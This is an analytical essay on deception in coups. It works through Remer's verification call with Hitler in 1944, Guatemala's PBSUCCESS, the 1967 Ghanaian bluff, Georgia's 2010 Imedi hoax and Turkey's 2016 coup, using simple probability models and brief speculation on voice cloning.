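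In Berlin, obedience was quick. At 16:15 Olbricht ordered the guards at the Bendlerblock to close every exit, and they did. Their officer then reported to Olbricht, who told him that Hitler was dead and that he should fight any SS men who arrived by lorry. The guards came from Major Otto Ernst Remer's battalion, the most important unit the plotters had to mobilise in the capital.

### Major Remer's telephone call

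Remer described his day in a report dated 22 July 1944, published in Remer and Schlee (1954), *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*. General Paul von Hase, the commandant of Berlin and a member of the plot, summoned him at 16:10. Hase told him that Hitler had had an accident, that power had passed to the army and that unrest was likely. Hase ordered him to seal off the government quarter and let nobody through, not even generals or ministers. Remer had the cordon in place by 18:30.

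Lieutenant Hans Hagen, who worked for the propaganda ministry in civilian life, was with Remer that afternoon. His October 1944 account is published in Hagen (1955), *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*. Hagen suspected a coup, partly because he thought he had seen a retired field marshal driving through Berlin in full uniform. With Remer's permission, he went to find out, and at 17:25 he was talking to Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Goebbels knew about the bomb but apparently not about the coup. He told Hagen to fetch Remer.

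Hagen did not dare enter Hase's office, so he sent a lieutenant in with the message that Hitler was alive and that Remer should come at once. If Remer did not reach Goebbels's home within twenty minutes, Hagen would assume that the plotters were holding him and have the SS storm the building. Remer arrived at 18:55, with two minutes to spare.

Goebbels asked Remer whether he was a convinced National Socialist, said he had spoken to Hitler minutes earlier, and put him through to Hitler's headquarters. Hitler said he was unhurt and asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer said he did. According to Taylor, Hitler had presented Remer with a decoration in person in November 1943. Hitler put Remer under his direct command and ordered him to crush all resistance. The plotters thus lost their main force in the capital.

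These accounts need some caution. When Remer wrote his report, the regime was hunting for accomplices, and he had just surrounded its ministries on a plotter's orders. He had an interest in saying that he had been suspicious from the start. Hagen, who largely backs him up, was a close friend and wrote partly to defend him.

Some evidence contradicts Remer's account. In October 1944 Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, asked about the findings of another officer's trial. The court had heard that Remer was at first inclined to carry out all of Hase's orders and went to Goebbels only after Hase gave him permission. Remer claimed that Hase had forbidden him to go, saying "Remer, you're staying here!" The security service replied to Bormann that other trials had confirmed Remer's account in its main points, but admitted that nobody had ever questioned him.

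Heinemann accepts the outline of the story, including the call, though he notes that the standard history by Peter Hoffmann relies here on eyewitnesses and Hagen's memoirs. He disputes the resulting legend that Remer's battalion put down the coup. Goebbels's home was about ten minutes' walk from the Bendlerblock, and Heinemann says it was already clear at 19:00 that the coup's headquarters was there. Yet the battalion's first soldiers reached its courtyard only shortly before midnight, in time to supply the firing squad. By then Herber and his colleagues had overpowered the plotters. Nazi propagandists preferred to credit Remer, a decorated front-line soldier, rather than staff officers from the office where the coup had begun.

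Remer's report partly explains the delay. He first gathered his scattered companies, prepared to defend the government buildings and sent for tanks. The call therefore deprived the plotters of the battalion at about 19:00 but did not end the coup.

### If someone could have forged Hitler's voice

In 1944 Hitler's question about his voice was a reasonable test, since only a gifted mimic could have passed it. Voice cloning would make it nearly useless today. Would that have helped the plotters or the regime?

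The plotters could not have faked Hitler's voice while telling everyone that he was dead. They would have needed a different story, in which a living Hitler ordered the army to take power from disloyal party leaders. That story might have worked better, since the soldiers' oath to Hitler would have helped the plotters. But the real Hitler could have contradicted it as soon as he reached a telephone or a microphone. Commanders would then have had opposite orders in the same voice, and many would probably have waited, as most of them did anyway.

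Forgery would have been more useful to the plotters as an excuse for dismissing Hitler's real call to Remer. They were already calling the radio reports lies, and the call was easy to attack because Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had arranged it from his own home. He was also the sort of party leader the plotters were accusing of a power grab. If Remer had believed that accusation and known that voices could be forged, he might have expected Goebbels to produce a fake Hitler.

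Remer had other evidence, however. By his own account, he had received no written orders and thought it odd that nobody mentioned a successor to Hitler. He had overheard that the plotters meant to arrest Goebbels and had taken the job away from his battalion, which made him think they distrusted him. They had told him to make the cordon especially strong around one block, which he discovered housed the SS security service. A lieutenant colonel they had sent with him assured him, unprompted, that he wasn't a spy. Above all, a friend he trusted had gone to Goebbels in person, and then Remer had met Goebbels face to face.

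Made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose Hitler was certain to make the call if he was alive, and Goebbels had a 1 percent chance of staging a convincing fake if Hitler was dead. If Remer had thought the two equally likely beforehand, the call should have made him 99 percent sure that Hitler was alive. If voice cloning had raised the chance of a fake to 50 percent, the same call should have made him only 67 percent sure. But if other evidence had already made him 80 percent sure, he would still have reached 89 percent. The effect of a forgeable voice therefore depends on how suspicious Remer was before the call, and his account of that is the least trustworthy part of his testimony.

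The effect of doubt would also have depended on whether troops had already deployed. A district commander who couldn't decide whom to believe kept his troops in barracks, which helped Hitler. By 18:30 Remer's men were already in the streets on the plotters' orders. If Remer had come away from Goebbels's home undecided, he might well have left them in place.

Voice cloning did not exist in 1944, but the call still did not convince everyone who heard about it. Later that evening, Remer's adjutant tried to win over an armoured unit by explaining that Hitler had personally put Remer in charge of restoring order. A colonel replied that only General Heinz Guderian could command the armoured forces. Remer could not tell which side the unit was on until a former commander of his battalion went to its assembly point and reported back that it supported Hitler.

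## Guatemala 1954 and Ghana 1967: small forces that claimed to be large ones

Deliberate bluffs by small forces are a better test of what a false claim can do than the Berlin plot, because the Berlin plotters had a real headquarters and Stauffenberg at first believed what he was telling the army. In June 1954 a few hundred rebels invaded Guatemala while a clandestine radio station spread rumours that the government was collapsing, and the president resigned within ten days or so. In April 1967 a Ghanaian lieutenant with about 120 men announced on national radio that he had dissolved the government, and no one contradicted him on air for four hours.

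### Operation PBSUCCESS

Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, let the Communist Party operate openly, and his land reform threatened the United Fruit Company, the main American business in the country. President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the CIA to overthrow him in an operation code-named PBSUCCESS. ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats, has published several officials' memories of the operation. One official said that it cost $20 million and that one American died.

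The visible part of the operation was an invasion from Honduras on 17 or 18 June under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas. Estimates of the size of his force vary, but all are small. An article on the website History Cooperative describes several hundred peasant soldiers stumbling through the countryside. Robert Woodward, then a senior State Department official, guessed that there were fewer than a hundred, "a rather motley crew of adventurers". In his account, they entered a wild border region with hardly any roads, the Guatemalan army moved up to meet them, and they got no further. For a day or two the State Department and the CIA thought the plot had failed.

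The radio campaign had started well before the invasion. The journalist Tim Weiner, whom Radio Survivor quotes, writes that a pirate station called the Voice of Liberation went on air on 1 May. David Atlee Phillips, a CIA contract officer and amateur actor, ran it. Once the invasion began, broadcasters spread rumours of the government's collapse and made a few hundred men sound like a major force. The CIA also jammed Guatemalan stations.

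Jamming mattered because the rebels had not captured Árbenz. A leader who is still free can normally answer a false claim himself, as Hitler did in 1944, but he needs a channel that people can hear and trust. Árbenz had already damaged that trust. By late April, according to a CIA history by Nick Cullather, quoted by the College of Wooster, official decrees and unofficial gangs had nearly ended freedom of speech and frightened independent newspapers and radio stations into silence. An independent station might have been more convincing than the government in reporting that the invaders were stuck near the border.

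When the invasion stalled, the Americans added aircraft. Woodward recalled that Washington sent William Pawley, a businessman and former ambassador, to Nicaragua. Its president, Anastasio Somoza, at least let the Americans use his air bases. Two or three old fighter planes then flew over Guatemala City, firing machine guns and dropping empty cartridges on the streets, though ADST's own summary says that American pilots bombed the city. Woodward also recalled that the CIA persuaded Guatemala's leading Catholic churchman to condemn the government's communist tendencies.

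Then, to Woodward's "complete surprise", the Guatemalan army turned against Árbenz and laid down its arms. Árbenz resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas, who had been unable to fight his way to the capital, entered it unopposed. After negotiations in San Salvador, he became president on 7 July.

### Did the radio do it?

Told in that order, the story looks like a nearly perfect manufactured fait accompli, and many people in the CIA saw it that way. Cullather, whom the agency hired as a historian in 1992, describes an "Agency legend" that Árbenz "lost his nerve" under air attacks and radio propaganda. He says Richard Bissell and other officials close to the operation promoted this legend. They had an obvious interest in an explanation that credited their own ingenuity. According to a publisher's description of the book version of his account, CIA director Allen Dulles concluded that the operation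 was a sound model for others despite "a long series of blunders".

One problem with the legend is that it explains why Árbenz resigned, when it needs to explain why the officers gave up. If the army had already refused to fight, Árbenz had lost the means to resist and had reason to resign even if he had kept his nerve.

The officers were also the people best placed to know that the radio was exaggerating, because soldiers near the border had met the invaders and stopped them. If fear of a huge rebel army broke the officers' will, we would expect that fear to have weakened once they had seen part of the army fail. This isn't quite decisive, since a commander who has halted one column can't easily check from a border post whether others are advancing elsewhere.

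It is also unclear how many Guatemalans heard the station, since that depended on its transmitter's range and how many people owned a radio. A weak signal and few radios would make mass panic unlikely, but the broadcasts could still have affected the army. Its officers were a small group, more likely than most people to have access to a radio, and those who missed a broadcast could have heard about it from a colleague. Rumours can gain strength as they spread this way, as in Chen, Lu and Suen's model, but an officer who hears one cannot be sure that everyone else heard the same thing at the same moment.

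Woodward's account of the turning point describes the planes, the churchman's speech and then the army's defection, but doesn't mention the radio. He gave it in a 1987 interview, and his memory was imperfect (he put the invasion in the first week of June), so the omission is only weak evidence. It does show that an official in the department could follow the operation at the time without coming to credit its success to broadcasting.

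### The power behind the bluff

A rival explanation is that the officers feared the United States. On this view, they knew Castillo Armas was weak but expected that beating him would only bring on a stronger attack, perhaps by American troops.

They had grounds for thinking so. Edward Clark, who had run the State Department's Guatemala desk until 1953, said that Washington's only real leverage had been "the threat of possible intervention which always hung over the area". Earlier in 1954, at a conference in Caracas, the Eisenhower administration had pushed the other American republics into adopting a resolution insinuating that Guatemala had become a communist beachhead. It had also considered intercepting a ship carrying weapons to the country from Czechoslovakia. Guatemalan officers would have known that the United States opposed their government even without the Voice of Liberation's broadcasts.

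The planes probably confirmed that the invaders had outside help. A few hundred peasant soldiers do not own fighter aircraft or the bases to fly them from, so somebody with an air force had to be helping them. The raids were meant to intimidate and, at least in Woodward's version, may have done little damage. But they were good evidence of that outside help, which mattered most, and an officer who inferred it from them would have been largely correct.

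Such a backer makes a large difference in the model of eleven commanders, where each joins only if she expects seven colleagues to join. Suppose a superpower's support raises the takeover's chance of holding from 0.05 to 0.60 even if nobody in the army joins. A commander will then join if she expects one colleague to do so, because that brings the chance to 0.69, just above her threshold of 2/3. If the support raises the starting chance above 2/3, she joins whatever she expects of the others, and a false broadcast is hardly needed. The Guatemalan officers had an even easier choice, since they only had to stop fighting.

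The officers may have been responding to a threat of invasion that the United States would not have carried out. Woodward had advised his superior, Henry Holland, that military intervention would violate many treaty commitments and destroy the Good Neighbor Policy, under which Washington had promised to stay out of its neighbours' affairs. An open invasion would have been even harder to defend than a covert one. But the United States was able to invade, and the officers could not have found out whether it would by telephoning a colleague or driving to the border.

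The deception therefore exaggerated a threat that had real power behind it. It may have sped up the collapse, and the jamming made it harder for Árbenz to rally anyone. But there is no good reason to think the same broadcasts would have brought him down if the officers had believed Castillo Armas was on his own.

Eisenhower regarded PBSUCCESS as a template for overthrowing other communist governments. The CIA tried the approach again in 1961 against Fidel Castro's Cuba, and the Bay of Pigs invasion failed disastrously. Cuba and Guatemala differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of propaganda, but the failure is evidence against the idea that the CIA's technique worked against any opponent.

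### Accra, 17 April 1967

No foreign power is known to have backed the Ghanaian bluff. A junta of soldiers and police, the National Liberation Council (NLC), had ruled Ghana since overthrowing President Kwame Nkrumah in February 1966. The attempt to overthrow the NLC is the earliest of the Ghanaian coup attempts that Singh studied, which Good Authority dates from 1967 to 1981. Most of what follows comes from the 28 April issue of The Legon Observer (1967), a fortnightly journal. It printed the government's statements and was strongly hostile to the rebels, whom it called misguided soldiers.

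Their leader was Lieutenant Samuel Arthur, who was in temporary command of a reconnaissance squadron at Ho, a town north-east of the capital, Accra. The NLC said he had two other officers and 120 men with him. Dan Frimpong, a retired Ghanaian brigadier general, gives the same numbers and identifies the officers as Lieutenant Moses Yeboah and Second Lieutenant Eric Osei-Poku.

The first deception took place during the squadron's night drive to Accra, which took its armoured vehicles across a guarded bridge and past several police posts. According to the NLC's chairman, Lieutenant General Joseph Ankrah, the rebels used an official exercise as cover, and the police did not report the convoy because they already knew about the exercise. The Observer's correspondent was scornful, because the men who overthrew Nkrumah had used the same trick and one of them, Akwasi Afrifa, had described it in a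 book.

From about 4.30 a.m. the rebels seized the army headquarters at Flagstaff House, the Castle and Broadcasting House. They killed Lieutenant General Emmanuel Kotoka, the head of the armed forces and the main architect of the 1966 coup.

At 6 a.m. Arthur announced on Radio Ghana that the NLC was dissolved and a military junta had replaced it. He told NLC members to report to Flagstaff House "or they will have themselves to blame". This broadcast was close to what Singh recommends, since it presented the change as finished and ordered the losers to turn themselves in.

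Arthur also compensated for his junior rank by announcing a junta of more senior officers instead of naming himself as the new ruler. Its members were a lieutenant colonel from the parachute battalion at Tamale, in the north, a major from the 3rd Battalion and a major from the reconnaissance regiment. A listener could easily conclude that three important units had joined. Ankrah said that afternoon that all three officers were in Accra for "promotion exercises" and that investigators were still finding out how far they were involved. If they knew nothing of the plan, Arthur had borrowed their names, much as the Berlin plotters used Witzleben's. Their absence from their units would have helped him, because their subordinates could not easily check with them in person.

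### Four hours of waiting

The broadcast helped keep most of the army from acting, though it didn't win the army over to Arthur. The Observer complained about officers who wanted to "watch events" and then fight for whichever side was winning, and about others who were cowardly or indifferent. It said their inaction had let a tiny band neutralise a loyal majority. This is an angry editorial rather than an interview study, and it doesn't identify the officers, but its description closely matches what officers later told Singh about how they chose sides.

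Checking was also dangerous. Captain Borkloe, who lived near Flagstaff House, heard shooting, went to see what was happening and was killed. In the earlier model, a commander who checks loses a modest amount, w. Borkloe lost as much as he would have by joining a failed coup. A satirical column in the Observer proposed that the heads of the army keep pigeons, dogs or mosquitoes as messengers because telephones and radio telephones could "apparently fail or be sabotaged". The joke suggests that readers had heard of communications breaking down that morning.

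Some people did not wait to oppose the coup. By 8 a.m., leaders of the national students' union had printed leaflets condemning the "so-called counter coup", though they asked students only to stay calm and await instructions. In the north, Afrifa, an NLC member who happened to be touring the region, took command of the paratroopers at Tamale and of the infantry battalion whose commander supposedly headed the new junta. Afrifa could now make false what Arthur's broadcast had implied about the paratroopers, but people in Accra would not have known this unless somebody told them.

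Radio Ghana repeated the announcement at 7 and 8 a.m. The repetitions added no evidence, and the lack of anything new may have begun to count against Arthur's claim, because people who are told that the whole army has changed sides expect to hear from the army soon. Suppose a listener at 6 a.m. was 80 percent sure that the junta was real. Suppose also that a real junta had an even chance each hour of producing a further sign of support, such as a declaration by another unit or a speech by its supposed leader. After four hours without one, she should be only 20 percent sure. The numbers are made up, but they show how a bluff can lose credibility without anyone exposing it.

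A forged speech by the lieutenant colonel could have supplied one of the missing signs, but it would also have given the real officer, who was in Accra, something specific to deny.

### How the bluff ended

At about 10 a.m. Captain Sowu, of the reconnaissance squadron in Accra, announced on the radio that the coup had failed. The Observer says that most Ghanaians had not taken sides until then and were relieved by the news. About an hour later John Harlley, the NLC's vice-chairman, confirmed it in his own broadcast.

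It is less clear how the rebels lost control before Sowu spoke. EAUMF's *Coup plotters Lts. Arthur and Yeboah executed at Teshie Range* gives the best explanation, but it is a blog post without sources. According to the post, Lieutenant Arthur went to the officers' mess after taking Broadcasting House and dissolving the government, left his gun outside and was arrested, and other officers disarmed his men.

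The Observer's satirist preferred to credit a crowd, mostly young girls and boys, who gathered by the walls of the Castle from 7 a.m. and hooted at the soldiers. He also implied that the rebels ran out of ammunition. Ankrah's account gives this some indirect support, because he said the rebels had killed the captain in charge of the ammunition when he refused to hand over the keys.

Neither account is reliable enough to settle the matter, but in both, people met the rebels face to face, at the Castle or in the mess. The names on the radio did not protect Arthur there, because he had only the men who were with him.

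The government's statements were inaccurate too. At 1.45 p.m. Ankrah told a press conference that all the members of the NLC were safe, although nobody was certain where Kotoka was. Kotoka was dead, and a foreign station reported this before Radio Ghana announced it at 6 a.m. the next day. Ankrah may not have known, but his assurance shows that a government can be wrong about who is alive even when it correctly reports who has won. Armed actors choosing between two broadcasts therefore cannot expect either to be right about everything.

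Arthur and Yeboah were sentenced to death on 5 May. Reuters (1967) reported that a firing squad shot them in front of about 20,000 people, just over three weeks after the attempt. Any officer who had hesitated to join Arthur would have felt he had judged the risk correctly.

The Observer itself stressed popularity, saying that the 1966 coup was as popular as the 1967 attempt was unpopular. Singh's interviews suggest that officers care less about a coup's popularity than about who is going to win. Comparing the two Ghanaian coups cannot separate these explanations, because the 1966 plotters were better liked and also had far more troops. By Afrifa's account, 600 men set out from Tamale alone.

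### What exposure changed

In Accra the plotters had a much better channel than the CIA had in Guatemala. They held the national broadcaster, whose listeners could assume that others were listening too, and for four hours nobody replied to them on air. Once Sowu did, the takeover collapsed. If every officer in the city had known at 6 a.m. that the new junta was three junior officers and 120 men, Arthur would probably have been defeated within an hour or two.

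The Guatemalan army learned early that the invaders were weak, because it stopped them, but its officers still gave up later. Knowing exactly how many men Castillo Armas had would not have helped them predict what the United States would do next. The comparison with Ghana is rough, since a foreign-backed invasion and a mutiny differ in other ways, but it suggests asking of any such bluff whether armed actors would have decided differently had they known the true size of the force they faced.

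Delay also affected the two bluffs differently. Arthur was safe for a few hours while other officers waited, because a determined company or two could presumably have crushed him. But he needed those officers to join him before they worked out how few men he had, and all he could do to persuade them was read the same announcement again. In Guatemala, delay gave the stronger party time to add pressure, since Castillo Armas's backers could supply an air force when his invasion stalled.

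## Georgia 2010 and Turkey 2016: false claims on real television channels

Lieutenant Arthur's announcement in Accra went unanswered on air for four hours, but two later claims on established television channels were answered much sooner. On 13 March 2010 Georgia's Imedi television ran a realistic bulletin about a Russian invasion that had not happened, and one of its presenters corrected it half an hour later. On 16 July 2016 Turkish soldiers forced a newsreader on the state broadcaster, TRT, to declare that the military had taken power. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was speaking on a private channel 13 minutes later.

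### Georgia's simulated invasion

Georgians had reason to fear an invasion. In August 2008 Russia had defeated Georgia in a five-day war over the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and Russian tanks had come within 45 km of the capital, Tbilisi. Georgians also had reason to believe Imedi. According to Global Voices, a survey the year before had found it to be the country's most trusted broadcaster.

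Civil Georgia's *Fake Report on Renewed War Triggers Panic, Anger on Imedi TV* (2010) describes how a weekly programme called Special Report began just before 8 p.m., when Imedi normally showed its main news. The presenter, Natia Koberidze, told viewers they were about to see a simulated bulletin about how events might develop. The usual newsreader then took over, and no caption marked the bulletin as fiction for the next half-hour. Anyone who switched on a few minutes late, expecting the news, missed the only clear warning. One of the few remaining clues was that the bulletin mentioned unrest on 7 June, which was nearly three months away.

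In the story, opposition leaders rejected the result of a local election and set up a "people's government", and Russian troops marched on Tbilisi. The producers used footage of the 2008 war and dubbed invented words over old footage of the Russian and American presidents. In The Moscow Times' *Spoof Report of Russian Attack Causes Panic in Georgia*, an economist called the broadcast "badly made" but said that many people took it for real. Evidently, the familiar newsreader and time slot convinced viewers despite the poor production.

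The newsreader attributed the report of President Mikheil Saakashvili's assassination to an opposition party, said that Imedi could not confirm it, and added that according to the president's office Saakashvili was somewhere safe. Time (2010) left out these qualifications and wrote that the channel had reported his murder. The newsreader also made a behavioural claim of the kind that plotters make. He said, citing the people's government, that three battalions had refused to support Saakashvili and now answered to that government.

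People reacted within minutes. Mobile networks failed, and calls to the ambulance service rose. Parents rang their children and told them to leave the cinema. Queues formed at cash machines and petrol stations, and some villagers near South Ossetia reportedly fled into the forest. Later reports linked at least three deaths to the shock.

Russian media also picked up the story. Robinson reported in *Fake report on Russian tanks sparks panic* that the news agency Interfax sent out news flashes about the invasion and the president's death, describing them as "alleged" and unconfirmed, and that a Moscow radio station interrupted its programmes with the news. A Georgian who looked abroad for a second source could therefore have found reports that only repeated Imedi's claims.

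Some units of the Georgian army reportedly took up defensive positions. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *When we were at war* reports that South Ossetia's leader, Eduard Kokoity, alleged the broadcast had allowed Georgia to bring extra forces up to the boundary, but he was not a neutral witness. The European Union's monitoring mission in Georgia said the area stayed calm afterwards (EUMM, 2010).

If units did move, they moved to defend the country. A false report of a foreign invasion gives loyal soldiers a reason to fight, whereas plotters need soldiers to think fighting is pointless. There is no sign that any battalion tried to join the fictional people's government. The episode is good evidence that a trusted channel can make people believe a false report and act on it within minutes, but poor evidence about whether armed actors would change sides.

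### How the belief ended

When the bulletin finished, Koberidze herself told anyone who had just switched on that these were not real events. She had to repeat this several times during the studio discussion because viewers kept phoning to complain about the panic. About an hour after the bulletin, Saakashvili's spokeswoman arrived at the studio and said on air that there should have been a caption. According to The Independent's *Fellow Georgians, Russia has declared war, the President is dead*, thousands of viewers believed the story for about half an hour.

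Some people learned the truth sooner. In *Exhibit A of a Terrible Propaganda Campaign*, the journalist Matthew Collin describes a friend who took a call and cried out that the Russians were attacking, then rang back and soon heard that it was a hoax. Phone calls about the supposed invasion interrupted a performance of *Twelfth Night* at a Tbilisi theatre. The actors left the stage and returned once they learned that the story was false, but by then few of the audience remained. David Cracknell, a former reporter who worked for the Georgian government, halted the foreign coverage by texting "Not true" to journalists.

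Others stayed afraid even after the correction. In Tskhinvali, the South Ossetian capital, Zarina Pukhaeva's husband got through to her by phone and told her there were no signs of war, but she didn't believe him. Collin's babysitter already knew the report was false when he came home, but she was still watching the road for tanks. Natalya Laliashvili missed the broadcast but panicked on Sunday morning, when she saw queues at cash machines and petrol stations and realised that something had happened. Imedi had withdrawn its story by then, but the people it had frightened were still queuing, and a passer-by could take the queues as separate evidence of trouble.

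Half an hour is a poor estimate of how long a determined deceiver would have, because Imedi's staff had always planned to explain that the bulletin was a simulation. People believe a channel that retracts its own story more readily than they believe a rival's denial, and plotters who held the station would have kept insisting that the story was true. They would also have had to deal with Saakashvili, who was free and did not need to appear that night.

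### When everybody checks at once

*Georgia* (Iremashvili, 2010) attributes the failure of the mobile networks to people seeking confirmation. So viewers who sensibly tried to check the story also prevented one another from checking it.

A mobile network can carry only a limited number of calls, and operators build it for a busy ordinary evening. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a city's network can connect 20,000 calls a minute. If 200,000 viewers try to call in the same minute, at most one in ten gets through. The others redial, so the network stays full after the first callers hang up. People passing the story on use the same lines as people trying to check it. Many calls that do connect are useless as checks because the person who answers has just watched the same bulletin.

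The model of the commander's choice treated the cost of checking, w, as fixed, but here it rises with the number of people who check. A broadcast is particularly likely to raise w because it reaches everyone at once, whereas a slow rumour would spread the calls out over time. The deceiver therefore gets some of the benefit of cutting the telephone lines without touching them.

A failed call can also look like confirmation, since telephones often do stop working in a war. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the invasion is real, and that a call would have a 90 percent chance of failing during an invasion but only a 5 percent chance on a normal evening. When her call fails, she should become about 82 percent sure that the invasion is real. But a frightened person could easily forget that everyone else who saw the bulletin is telephoning too. If she takes this into account,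 she should expect a 90 percent chance of failure whether or not the invasion is real, so the failed call is not evidence either way and she should stay at 20 percent.

The congestion in Georgia lasted only several minutes, though, which would give a deceiver very little time, and it didn't affect everyone. During the broadcast, EU monitors used a dedicated hotline to reassure the Russian border guards and the South Ossetian authorities, and verified that they had not raised their level of alert. This was probably the most important check anyone made that evening, because a Russian unit that mistook Georgian alarm for preparations to attack might have started a real war. Cracknell's text message also avoided the problem, since sending one denial to many journalists takes far less capacity than a separate call from each of them. Congestion from mass checking is therefore more of an obstacle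 for the public, and for officers who would ring a friend's mobile, than for headquarters with their own lines.

### Turkey, 15–16 July 2016

Unlike Imedi, the Turkish plotters had military force, including tanks, helicopters and fighter jets. They called themselves the Peace at Home Council and never announced who led it. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States.

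Most of the times below come from AP's *How Turkey's failed coup unfolded, hour by hour*, which KSL also ran. The 23:25 and 23:38 times come from The National's *Timeline of Turkey's failed coup*, and the 00:20 and 01:10 times come from the pro-government Daily Sabah's *Chronology of the fizzled coup attempt in Turkey* (2016).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:05 | Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım says on live television that a group in the military is attempting a coup |
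| 23:25 | Turkish channels report a statement, supposedly from the military, that it has taken power |
| 23:38 | CNN Türk, a private channel, reports that Erdoğan is safe |
| 00:13 | Soldiers force the newsreader Tijen Karaş to read the plotters' declaration on TRT |
| 00:20 | The defence minister calls the declaration fake |
| 00:26 | Erdoğan speaks on CNN Türk by video call |
| About 00:30 | Crowds begin to fill the streets, and the religious authorities tell mosques to summon people |
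| 01:01 | Aircraft begin striking Ankara's police headquarters, and later hit a branch of the satellite operator Türksat |
| 01:10 | General Ümit Dündar, commander of the First Army, speaks out against the coup |
| Early hours | TRT is posting on Twitter again, under the hashtag #failedcoup |

The last entry comes from Middle East Eye, which puts the mosque appeals slightly later, shortly after 01:00. The government also reached people by text message.

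The defence minister was partly right to call the declaration fake, because it did not come from the military's chain of command and the military as a whole had not taken power. But it did come from soldiers who had seized TRT, and a perfect check of its origin would have confirmed that. The prime minister had already contradicted it on television more than an hour before Karaş read it.

### The president and the other channels

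Singh told On the Media that the plotters' broadcast lacked credibility because they made a newsreader read an anonymous statement. When a general shows his own face and says he is taking charge, people assume he expects to succeed, because otherwise he would not take the risk. They cannot infer that from a newsreader with soldiers standing over her. Singh also saw the bloodshed as a sign of weakness. Strong coups tend to be quick and almost silent, and jets attacking targets in Ankara suggested that these plotters were using force to make up for a lack of support.

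They had also left CNN Türk on the air, although they hadn't forgotten about private channels. Bellingcat's *Transcript Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group version 2.6* (2016) reproduces the messages from their WhatsApp group. At around midnight, one of them warned the group that "Privately owned TV stations must be silenced", according to Techdirt's *This Is What It Was Like To Take Part*. Erdoğan's call came less than half an hour later. Soldiers eventually forced CNN Türk off the air, but by then the coup was unravelling, according to The Intercept's *Turkey's President Survives Coup Attempt* (2016). Police and a crowd soon retook the building, according to Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt 5. Repelling the putschists and operations* (2016), another pro-government account, and normal broadcasts resumed.

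Healy stresses that Erdoğan was free. Soldiers went from broadcaster to broadcaster, which Healy considers sensible because seizing the national stations would once have silenced the head of state for the crucial hours. Erdoğan apparently could not reach a studio either, but he only needed a phone and one channel that would show it. Árbenz was also free in 1954, but the CIA was jamming Guatemalan stations.

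Healy compares the call with the failed Spanish coup of February 1981, when officers seized the lower house of parliament. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform at about one in the morning and said he had ordered the military to uphold the constitution. Singh says this broadcast defeated the coup. The king was a well-known figure with a military rank, the kind of speaker Singh thinks the Turkish plotters should have used.

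Erdoğan looked much less commanding. Healy points out that if the coup had succeeded, people would have remembered the same pictures as "a desperate little man speaking from a tiny screen". He was also asking for help. People came out, but if the streets had stayed empty, his appeal might have hurt him, as pleading on air hurt the Ghanaian government against Rawlings.

### Was it the call?

Erdoğan's supporters like the account in which his call saved the country, and some of the chronology comes from pro-government newspapers. The coup's failure has at least three other possible explanations.

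One explanation for the failure of Turkey's 2016 coup is that too little of the military supported it. The plotters captured the chief of the general staff, General Hulusi Akar, but he reportedly refused to sign their orders or endorse the coup on television. According to the analysis that the European Press Prize republished, their WhatsApp messages repeatedly mention taking Dündar, the commander of the First Army, hostage. They evidently did not expect him to join. At about 02:00 a soldier at the special forces headquarters, acting on his commander's orders, shot one of the plotters' generals. Men like these were probably not waiting to see who would win. Some of the officers who stayed in barracks may have been, but we know much less about them.

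Another explanation for the coup's failure is that the plotters started early. They had reportedly planned to begin at about 03:00 but feared exposure and moved at about 21:30. They closed the Bosphorus bridges on a Friday evening, when traffic was heavy and many people were out. At 03:00 most of the country would have been asleep, perhaps including the prime minister and the president. The early start helps to explain why Yıldırım got on air first and why the plotters had secured neither Erdoğan nor the private channels. It therefore largely complements Singh's and Healy's accounts by giving a reason for the mistakes they describe.

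The third is street resistance. Ali Türkşen, a former Turkish colonel, told Middle East Eye that the call was the catalyst, but that Erdoğan needed the people's support and the coup was over once they took to the streets. The WhatsApp messages fit this account. None mentions Erdoğan's speech, but after it most units asked for support because crowds were surrounding them. The plotters responded with increasingly desperate orders to use lethal force.

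The call cannot explain all of the resistance. AP reported that people entered the streets about four minutes after the call began, so some must already have been on their way. Municipal buses and refuse lorries blocked army barracks, which would have required somebody to organise drivers. The mosques also reached people who were not watching television.

Still, the call gave a very large number of people the same instruction at the same moment, and it showed them that the president was free and giving orders. Rumours on Twitter had claimed that he was on a plane over Germany, asking for asylum. The coup was probably in serious trouble before 00:26, because it had started early, it had no named leader and the government had got on air first. Without the call, it might have lasted longer and killed more people. Whether it might have succeeded depends on what those officers in barracks would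 have done.

The deceivers in Georgia and Turkey each had only part of what a manufactured fait accompli needs. Imedi had credibility but no force, so even an officer who believed the report had nobody to join. The Turkish plotters had forces that an officer could join by leading his men out of the gate, but by 00:30 anyone with a television could have learned that the president, the prime minister and the defence minister were all free and opposed to the coup. In both cases the deceivers held only one channel among several. A Georgian who changed channel that Saturday would presumably have found the usual programmes, and so had reason to doubt that an invasion was under way.

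### Would viewers believe the call today?

In 2016 hardly anyone had reason to think that a live video call from the president could be fake, whereas a viewer today would know that a computer can generate a face and a voice. The picture did not establish where Erdoğan was, and accounts still differ. Daily Sabah reports that he spoke from the Marmaris district, on the south-west coast, while Techdirt reports that he was on a plane in flight.

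But viewers also saw Hande Fırat, a journalist many of them knew, interviewing Erdoğan live and holding up her own phone. A sceptical viewer would have had to suppose either that Fırat and her channel were part of a deception or that someone had fooled her during a live conversation. Fooling her that way is now possible, but less likely than fooling a viewer with a clip of unknown origin. CNN Türk had also reported 48 minutes before the interview that Erdoğan was safe, and he appeared in person among supporters at Istanbul's main airport before dawn.

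A little doubt might still have mattered because of the way crowds form. Tucker (2016), in *Tweeting Turkey, or how social media may have fundamentally changed the future*, draws on the political scientist Timur Kuran's argument that each person joins a protest only when enough others have. Suppose ten people live on a street. The first goes out regardless, the second goes out once one person is out, the third once two are out, and so on, so all ten end up outside. But if doubts about the call make the second person wait until two people are out, nobody follows the first.

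A real city is less fragile than this, because many people have low thresholds and because they had more than one reason to go out. The mosques would have helped most, because a forger would find it hard to imitate thousands of them at once and people can hear their own mosque without a screen. Whether the call was real would hardly have mattered to a soldier on the Bosphorus Bridge, who could see the crowd it had helped to bring there.

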